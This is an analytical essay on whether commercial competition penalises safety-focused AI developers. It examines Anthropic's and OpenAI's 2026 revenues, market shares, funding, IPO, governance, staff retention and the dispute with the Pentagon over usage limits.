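Operating margin is the profit from running the business as a share of revenue. OpenAI's margin of −109% means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Both companies adjust the figure by leaving out some expenses, such as pay in shares. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue here is calculated from the 18% growth it reported for the second quarter.

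The table overstates Anthropic's lead. Both companies sell some of their models through cloud providers, which keep a cut of each sale. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. If the provider keeps $25, Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and a $25 expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so it would report $75 of revenue and the same profit. US accounting rules permit both methods, depending on which company controls the sale to the customer.

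The difference explains why reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue conflicted. Axios and other outlets reported in September that it had reached $70 billion, but Mills reported in October that the true figure was $50 billion. OpenAI had prepared the larger number using Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

Anthropic's run-rate at the end of September was about $71 billion, so by the same method the two companies were almost level. The $70 billion deserves some suspicion, since OpenAI produced it to look good beside a rival and the two companies annualise their sales slightly differently. As a rougher check, raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion gives about $14 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion. Anthropic was probably ahead over the quarter, but by much less than in the published revenues.

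The gap has widened since. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was still at $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below its plan. People at the company blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 models. Both that article and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) report that OpenAI responded by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run-rate in October alone.

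Anthropic owes its lead to business customers. In November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that its business revenue had doubled in a quarter while consumer revenue grew by 20%, and that each now made up half of the total. Her figures imply that OpenAI's business sales rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took $13.1 billion in usage fees from businesses in the first half of 2026, about 80% of its revenue. If usage fees remained at that share of revenue, they were over $13 billion in the third quarter.

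Friar blamed OpenAI's weakness in this market on its contract with Microsoft, an explanation unrelated to safety. She says in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, that the contract had kept OpenAI from selling widely through other cloud providers, and that Anthropic's success showed her how much such sales were worth. As finance chief, she has reason to blame an old contract rather than the product. Still, a customer who already buys computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill, and that convenience has some value whatever the customer thinks of Anthropic's safety tests.

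In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic took about a quarter of its and OpenAI's combined revenue. A year later it took 63%, or about 55% if OpenAI's sales are counted by Anthropic's method. If market competition shrank safety-branded developers, Anthropic's share should have fallen.

### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third. Growth rates tend to fall as companies get bigger, but Anthropic's quarterly increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

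Lower prices account for a small part of this. According to the amended filing, quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, growth would have been about 52%. The true effect may differ, because customers use more when prices fall.

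Competition probably mattered more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for customers. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's results, dates the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best known of those models, to 4 September. It therefore had less than four weeks of the quarter to take customers from Anthropic and can't explain the whole quarter's results. The report also mentions strong demand for the earlier GPT-5.6.

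In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, offers several more reasons. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, and were impressed by Astra. Some people claim that usage dips in the summer. Customers also had trouble with the data-retention terms of Fable, another Anthropic model. If Anthropic keeps customers' data to catch misuse, the sales it loses as a result are a cost of care. Mowshowitz doesn't estimate the effect of any of these causes, so the data terms could have cost Anthropic a great deal or almost nothing.

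Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for the company's coding tool and other products is nearing saturation. Later evidence makes this less likely. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A company short of customers would have little need to do that. Its run-rate then rose by about 14% in October. One month is weak evidence, especially with a measure that exaggerates good months, but Mowshowitz had predicted a recovery before Anthropic published the figure.

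### Who leads in which market?

Google and Meta do not report separate sales for their AI models, so revenue alone gives a poor picture of the wider market. Surveys and usage data fill some of the gap, but they measure different things, and several of the best-known figures predate most of Anthropic's growth in 2026.

Menlo Ventures publishes the most quoted estimates of business spending on language models. Its November 2025 survey of about 500 AI decision-makers at American companies put Anthropic's share at 40%, up from 12% in 2023. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%, and Google's had risen from 7% to 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so it benefits from this finding, and a sample of that size can easily miss a few very large buyers. But the revenue figures Anthropic and OpenAI later reported are consistent with the survey's main conclusion.

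Coding is Anthropic's best market. The inter.capital page puts Claude's share of business coding work at between 42% and 54%, against roughly 21% for OpenAI. It calls the data independent, but the numbers match those in two 2025 surveys by Menlo, an investor in Anthropic.

Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and bill payment to American businesses, counts how many of its customers pay each AI developer. Around January 2026, roughly one in five paid Anthropic, up from about one in 25 a year earlier, and a little over a third paid OpenAI. Ramp's data come from actual payments, an advantage over a survey. However, Ramp counts a company that spends $20 a month the same as one that spends $2 million, and it misses purchases made through a cloud provider. Its customers also include many young technology companies. Ramp's results are consistent with Menlo's because Anthropic had fewer business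 customers than OpenAI in late 2025, but those customers spent more.

Developers who want to switch easily between models often use OpenRouter, which passes their requests to many competing AI companies. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Claude handled most of the programming work on OpenRouter for most of the period studied. But in the autumn of 2025, xAI briefly had the largest share of all tokens on the service after it offered a coding model for free. Token counts show what people use when switching is easy, but an AI company can raise its share by giving its product away. The counts also exclude usage by large companies that buy directly from an AI company.

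Among consumers, Anthropic is a minor competitor. Parameter cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 50% of web visits to the leading AI services in March 2026, down from 66% the previous July. Google's Gemini had 22% and Claude 10%. These figures exclude phone apps and don't measure how many users pay. OpenAI reported that 1.2 billion people used its products each week in the autumn of 2026, and that nearly 100 million paid. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, said in June that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

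| Market | What the figure measures | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Share of spending on language models (Menlo Ventures) | November 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Business | Share of Ramp's customers that pay the developer | About January 2026 | About 20% | Just over a third | – |
| Consumers | Share of web visits to leading AI services (Sensor Tower) | March 2026 | 10% | 50% | 22% |

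Claude does far better with professional buyers, who can measure whether its code works, than with consumers, who cannot test a model's reliability and have to rely on a brand. If the public rewarded a reputation for safety, one might expect Claude to do best among consumers. The pattern fits the idea that Anthropic sells mainly on capability, but it does not rule out demand for safety among businesses, which have more to lose than consumers if a model leaks data or makes an expensive mistake.

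### Google, xAI and Meta

Google, xAI and Meta have all made safety less central to their public image than Anthropic has, and their fortunes differ widely.

Google has gained ground with both businesses and consumers, and Ehsan notes that its cloud business grew by 103% in a year. Some of that growth comes from Anthropic, which has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Google also owns part of Anthropic, and Ehsan points out that some of what cloud companies invest in Anthropic returns to them as spending, so it is hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without those investments. Because Google earns money from Anthropic's success as well as its own, it is hard to treat as a rival that either beat or lost to a safety-branded developer.

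Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest commercial contrast with Anthropic. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that xAI had revenue of $107 million and a net loss of nearly $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $1,382 million, about 13 times as much. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026. By that October, Anthropic had agreed to buy computing power from several large suppliers, including the combined business, SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI would presumably have kept that capacity if it had enough customers of its own.

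Meta spent years giving away the weights of its Llama models, the numerical settings needed to run them. It had 9% of business use in Menlo's mid-2025 survey. Advertising brings Meta about $200 billion a year, so weak demand for its models does not threaten its survival.

The records of xAI and Meta show that a developer can put less emphasis on safety and still fail to win many business customers. They are weaker evidence that safety helps, because Meta gave away its main product and xAI started two years after Anthropic. Selection arguments compare firms that are alike except in how much care they take, and no two companies here are nearly that similar.

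### How much costly care could Anthropic afford?

A developer can grow quickly without earning a surplus to spend on safety. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, but lost $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to the $5 billion of short-notice computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026, and only one of its last seven quarters was profitable.

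The net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, but little of it came from running the business. Anthropic had borrowed money from investors who could convert their loans into shares. As the company's valuation rose, the right to those shares became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

OpenAI is in a much weaker financial position than Anthropic. Dina puts its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. Landymore's figure is $13.5 billion, probably because it includes expenses that OpenAI's adjustment leaves out. By either figure, OpenAI lost an average of more per month that quarter than Anthropic lost in the first nine months of 2026. Anyone who argues that taking care over safety ruins a company would have to explain why the developer with the more persistent safety brand has the smaller losses.

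Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and concludes that it has used up very little of its investors' money. With these reserves, it could pay for extensive testing or survive losing several large customers.

Its future bills are even larger. Reports of its total commitments vary because Anthropic kept signing contracts and some totals exclude leases. In early October, *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on Reuters, reported at least $518 billion, 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel. Later that month, Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone and as much as $750 billion with leased chips. Rijo found $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November, and EconoTimes reported the most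 complete figure, $900.9 billion, on 10 November.

EconoTimes reports that about $70.7 billion of that total is due in the year to September 2027, which is 87% of October's run-rate. Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Sales at October's record level would therefore not cover its computing bills for the rest of the decade. Some contracts also require Anthropic to pay for capacity it does not use.

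Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that contracts signed by June 2026 guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that it therefore "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly". OpenAI has taken a similar risk. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion by the end of the decade and its cash at more than $130 billion.

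Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and could have put heavy pressure on the company. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer rival models and could have moved work away from Claude quickly. In September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from more than 950 a year earlier, and about 250 of them had spent at least $10 million. Anthropic probably relies less on its two largest customers now, although this can't be confirmed from the number of large accounts alone.

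Most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers using more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. This shows that they find Claude useful, but it also means that Anthropic's sales depend on how heavily they use it, and they can cut back without closing an account.

If a new safeguard drove away a tenth of Anthropic's sales without reducing its costs, the company would lose about $8 billion a year in revenue at October's run-rate. That is most of its adjusted operating profit, which was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or $10 billion a year. Anthropic's reserves could cover the loss for many years if it had no other use for them, but it has promised that money, and far more, to suppliers of computing power. Growth has given Anthropic enough money to pay for expensive safeguards,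 but it signed those supply contracts expecting more growth, which makes lost sales harder to accept.

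## Have investors and skilled staff favoured safety-branded developers?

Most of Anthropic's cash came from investors, so Milton Friedman's exception for firms with outside funding applies to it too. Such a company can pay for safety measures that earn nothing as long as somebody else supplies the money. How much this counts against the selection argument depends on why the investors invested. Those who value safety for its own sake may protect costly measures, while those who want growth, or a large customer for their own data centres, have reason to protect them only while they don't interfere with those aims.

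### The early backers

Anthropic's first investors cared about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI risk for years, led its $124 million round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. Tallinn has since written that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price, and that he thinks they wanted to limit venture capitalists' influence on their early strategy. If he is right, ordinary investors would also have funded the company, but the safety brand gave the founders a choice of backers.

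Tallinn's policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so he too was investing partly for growth. The brand also put off some people with similar worries. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 for non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and often treats AI risk as a priority. When FTX collapsed, its administrators had to sell the stake, which Augment puts at roughly 8% of Anthropic. They raised about $1.3 billion from two sales in 2024. Augment gives the proceeds as $884 million, but that figure covers only the first sale. Most of the buyers were institutions looking for a return.

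Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of FTX's stake in the company, citing national security. In July 2025, however, Dario Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf states. He disliked enriching authoritarian governments, but wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without their capital. He still opposed building the most important data centres there. Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX helped to lead the next one. This episode comes closest in Anthropic's funding history to what selection arguments predict, because the company relaxed a restraint that limited its access to capital and its chief executive gave competition as the reason.

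### Cloud companies and growth investors

Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and promised up to $2 billion more that October. Amazon committed $4 billion in September 2023, and Augment puts Amazon's total commitment by 2026 at up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones. Both companies sell computing power to Anthropic and resell Claude to their own customers. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a research note from the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) describes them as Anthropic's largest shareholders and largest revenue counterparties, and estimates that they may account for 15% to 30% of its revenue.

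Microsoft's deal with Anthropic is the clearest example of a supplier investing in its customer. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from it. Microsoft would have had good reason to sign even if it had no interest in AI safety. Other suppliers, including the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, invested in the 2026 round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

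Large financial investors began backing Anthropic as its sales took off. The venture firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025, and the investment firm ICONIQ led one of $13 billion in September. Singapore's state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion round in February 2026. Some investors also own stakes in Anthropic's rivals, including Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence as well as Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* expects most institutions to hold a bit of every large AI company, which would not favour safety-branded developers over the others.

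The valuations fit this reading. The June 2026 figures below come from Rolfes, and the others are prices reported for funding rounds or sales of existing shares.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's value as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | About $4 billion | About $29 billion | 14% |
| Early 2024 | About $18 billion | About $86 billion | 21% |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $300 billion | 21% |
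| Autumn 2025 | $183 billion | $500 billion | 37% |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | $852 billion | 113% |

Anthropic marketed itself on safety throughout, but its valuation relative to OpenAI's hardly changed between early 2024 and March 2025. It then rose as Anthropic's sales caught up with OpenAI's. Investors therefore seem to have paid mostly for growth, though safety may have helped produce that growth.

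Safe Superintelligence is a useful case because it has no sales for investors to value. They valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, and Rolfes still used that figure in June 2026, when he placed the company in his lowest category, "distressed". That is about $640 million for each of the roughly 50 people it later employed. These investors accepted a plan that puts safety ahead of products, but they may mainly have been betting on Ilya Sutskever. Thinking Machines Lab, whose founders also came from OpenAI but emphasised safety less, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had a product. Nvidia made a large investment in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026, but it sells the chips that AI companies need, so it may have had other commercial reasons to invest.

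### The public listing

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering in November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering of its kind, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised another $26 billion in a private placement. The share price then fluctuated sharply.

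| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 |
| 25 November | About $82 |
| Lowest price up to 2 December | $73.85 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |
| 4 December, early trading | $124.17, a record, then $114.44 |

Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) gives the first day's close. Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026) gives the low and the price for 25 November. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives the close on 3 December, when the market valued the company at $1.58 trillion. The last prices are from the Chinese site TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

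Investors were willing to fund Anthropic, a company that calls itself obsessed with safety. But on 21 December Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and funds that track the index will have to buy its stock whatever their managers think of the company.

### Who can make Anthropic drop a safeguard?

Shareholders may sue the directors of an ordinary company for turning down profit for the public's sake. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to accept it, even if they had distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other considerations.

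The law allows such directors to be careful more than it requires them to be. Anthropic is registered in Delaware, where shareholders in a listed company need a combined holding worth up to $2 million to sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. Members of the public cannot sue over it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

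Anthropic added a body of its own, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and vote together through a single special share, which pays nothing and which they cannot sell. One of them is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic has announced. Ortutay explains how the company fills the seven seats on its board:

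- The Trust elects three directors.
- Other shareholders elect three. The founders hold 50.1% of these votes.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee must agree. Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control that committee.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust has four of the seven board seats. That is correct only if the seventh director, whom the founders can probably block, is counted as the Trust's. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic and can overrule the Trust with the employees' votes. He expects the Trust to take over once enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

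These arrangements make it hard for outside shareholders to force Anthropic to drop a safeguard. They do much less to stop the founders, who own shares and have a business to run, from dropping one themselves. A falling share price can still put indirect pressure on the founders by making it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

### What the S-1 tells investors

Risk warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In the filing, the company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI disaster. It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay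 purchases, decline to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as an admission that Anthropic does not fully maximise profit. He thinks that in it Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as it can. He may be right, but the S-1 would look the same if Anthropic had become less willing to make those sacrifices. Long lists of risks are also weak evidence of what managers expect, since companies include them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

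Mowshowitz finds two positions in the S-1 that come close to the selection argument. Anthropic, which popularised the idea of a race to the top, will not slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Many safety researchers regard this as among the most dangerous steps a developer could take.

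### Does the share price include a discount for safety?

Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "could cause some investors to discount the stock". Rolfes's figures appear to show such a discount. He estimated that investors were paying 20.5 times run-rate revenue for Anthropic that month, and 26 to 34 times for OpenAI. At OpenAI's multiples, Anthropic would have been worth $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of $965 billion.

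But most of this gap may come from the two companies' different ways of counting sales through partners. Anthropic's method raises OpenAI's September revenue by 40%. If it would raise June revenue by the same percentage, OpenAI's multiple falls to between 18 and 24, a range that includes Anthropic's.

OpenAI is also a poor comparison because it too is a public benefit corporation, so any discount for that legal form should affect both it and Anthropic. xAI belongs to a rocket company, and Google and Meta depend on advertising revenue. The public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller. AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that Anthropic is the first company devoted purely to AI to list its shares, and that investors are still working out how to value it.

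Even Anthropic's total value is uncertain. MarketWatch put it at $1.58 trillion, while CBS News reported that it briefly exceeded $2 trillion on the first day, at a lower share price. The larger figure probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. On 3 December, investors were therefore paying about 20 or 26 times October's run-rate, depending on which shares one counts, and a large discount could go undetected within that range.

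Price movements don't settle whether investors favour safety-branded developers. During Anthropic's weak first week of trading, Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that the company's governance and the supply of new shares were partly to blame. The stock then gained nearly 50% in six trading days under the same governance. A permanent governance discount could still lower the price, but it cannot explain both the fall and the recovery. The price rose by an average of 6.7% a day over those six days, so a 2% loss in value caused by the announcement of a new safeguard would have been almost impossible to detect.

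The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A fall in its share price could therefore mean that shareholders had lost patience with the computing bills or that they disliked the safeguards.

Ortutay reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a measurable cost of its public mission. At the price on 3 December, that stock was worth about $79 billion. Investors bought the shares anyway, so they will tolerate a large, known expense in a company growing this fast. They might react differently to a safeguard that slowed the growth.

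### Who stays and who leaves

Anthropic's staff could also protect its safety practices, because a developer that loses its best researchers soon falls behind. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire used public career profiles to track technology workers between employers and count how many stayed at each company for at least two years.

| Developer | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
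| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

Public profiles can be out of date, and the groups were small. Anthropic had only about 160 employees in mid-2023. In a group of 150, chance could shift the retention rate by about six percentage points in either direction, so Anthropic and DeepMind were effectively level. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is larger and harder to attribute to chance. DeepMind's figure is hard to interpret because the company has reportedly bound some British staff to contracts that bar them from working for competitors for up to a year.

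The eight-to-one ratio partly reflects how fast Anthropic was hiring. Suppose that people who leave one company choose their next employer purely according to the number of openings. The expected ratio of moves from OpenAI to Anthropic to moves in the other direction is then

(q₁ / q₂) × (h₂ / h₁),

where q is the share of staff who leave in a year, h is yearly hiring relative to the size of the company, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for OpenAI and Anthropic. The sizes of the two companies cancel out. SignalFire's retention rates suggest that OpenAI's staff left about 1.65 times as often. If Anthropic was hiring twice as fast for its size, the expected ratio would be about 3.3. The actual ratio was more than twice that, so on these assumptions engineers did prefer Anthropic, though the ratio cannot reveal why.

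### Mission, money and prestige

Safety researchers' moves are better evidence of whether mission affects where people work. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic within weeks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in August to concentrate on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, estimated that about half of its roughly 30 staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had gone. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but several other safety staff also left publicly that year.

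Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is unusually clear evidence that some staff put safety ahead of money. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let him keep the shares.

When safety researchers gather at one company, the industry does not necessarily become more careful. If people who will argue for costly precautions leave OpenAI for Anthropic, their move may protect Anthropic's safety practices while weakening OpenAI's.

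People have also left Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparations for severe AI risks. The same month Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it is, both at the company and in his own life, to let values govern actions. Schulman had already left after about six months at Anthropic and soon joined Thinking Machines Lab. These cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that Anthropic does not keep everyone who came for its mission.

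In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers packages reportedly worth $100 million or more, a rough test of whether pay would draw them away from their employers. Its announcement of a new superintelligence team named 11 recruits, including seven from OpenAI, two from DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Amodei said that many of his staff had turned Meta down, which he credited to their belief in the mission. He also said that Anthropic would not match individual offers because that would be unfair to their colleagues. However, OpenAI had far more employees than Anthropic, and nobody has published how many people at each company received an offer.

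Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay. Its valuation tripled between March and September 2025, and by 3 December 2026 it was about 26 times the March 2025 figure. An employee whose shares were worth $4 million in March 2025 would now have about $103 million, though this ignores the new shares Anthropic has issued since, which reduce the gain considerably. Someone who refused Meta's money out of conviction may therefore have ended up nearly as rich as someone who took it. Technical prestige was another reason to stay, because ambitious engineers like to work on the leading coding model whatever they think about safety.

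xAI shows that a famous owner, huge computing resources and a rising valuation are not enough to keep people. Half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026. Musk's management and the merger with SpaceX may explain that better than xAI's attitude to safety does.

Anthropic's listing has made it harder to tell whether its staff are motivated by the mission or by money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company divided between effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the listing, and an acrimonious break with the safety movement that helped to create it. Anthropic had about 5,000 employees by June 2026, most of whom joined after its valuation started rising sharply. Moadel reports that the finance chief has already sold $75 million of stock, but that other holders face restrictions on selling for up to 180 days. The last restrictions should expire around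 mid-May 2027. After that, employees who stayed mainly for the money will find it easier to leave, so a new count like SignalFire's would be much better evidence of whether the mission keeps staff than the 2025 count.

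## What did refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US Department of Defense could use Claude. The government punished it the next day, and a rival made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. This decision is a candidate for an event study because it can be dated more precisely than most costly safety decisions.

In an event study, economists compare what happened after a dated event with what they would have expected without it:

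effect = observed change − expected change.

They usually apply this to share prices. If a company's shares normally move in step with the market but fall 5% on the day of an announcement while the market falls 1%, the announcement probably caused the other 4%. The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens at the same time.

Neither condition holds well here. Newspapers had covered the dispute since January, and Anthropic's refusal, the government's punishment and OpenAI's deal all came within about two days, so their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic also had no listed shares until November 2026. The evidence has to come from contracts, revenue and app downloads instead.

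### From negotiation to blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

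In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

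On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it still refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that the military needs it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

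At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing power and also sell to the armed forces. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

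OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon a few hours later, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

Anthropic may never have lost its $200 million agreement. Government lawyers later argued in court that the company had suffered little harm, partly because agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. But Anthropic certainly failed to get the new work on GenAI.mil.

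### The government's case

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the best argument for the Pentagon. It argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology, or set conditions on it, creates a risk for military operations even if the supplier never intends sabotage. On this view, elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how the country fights, and a company that wants a say in those decisions is an unsuitable supplier.

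Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, also complained that Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found such concerns reasonable. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

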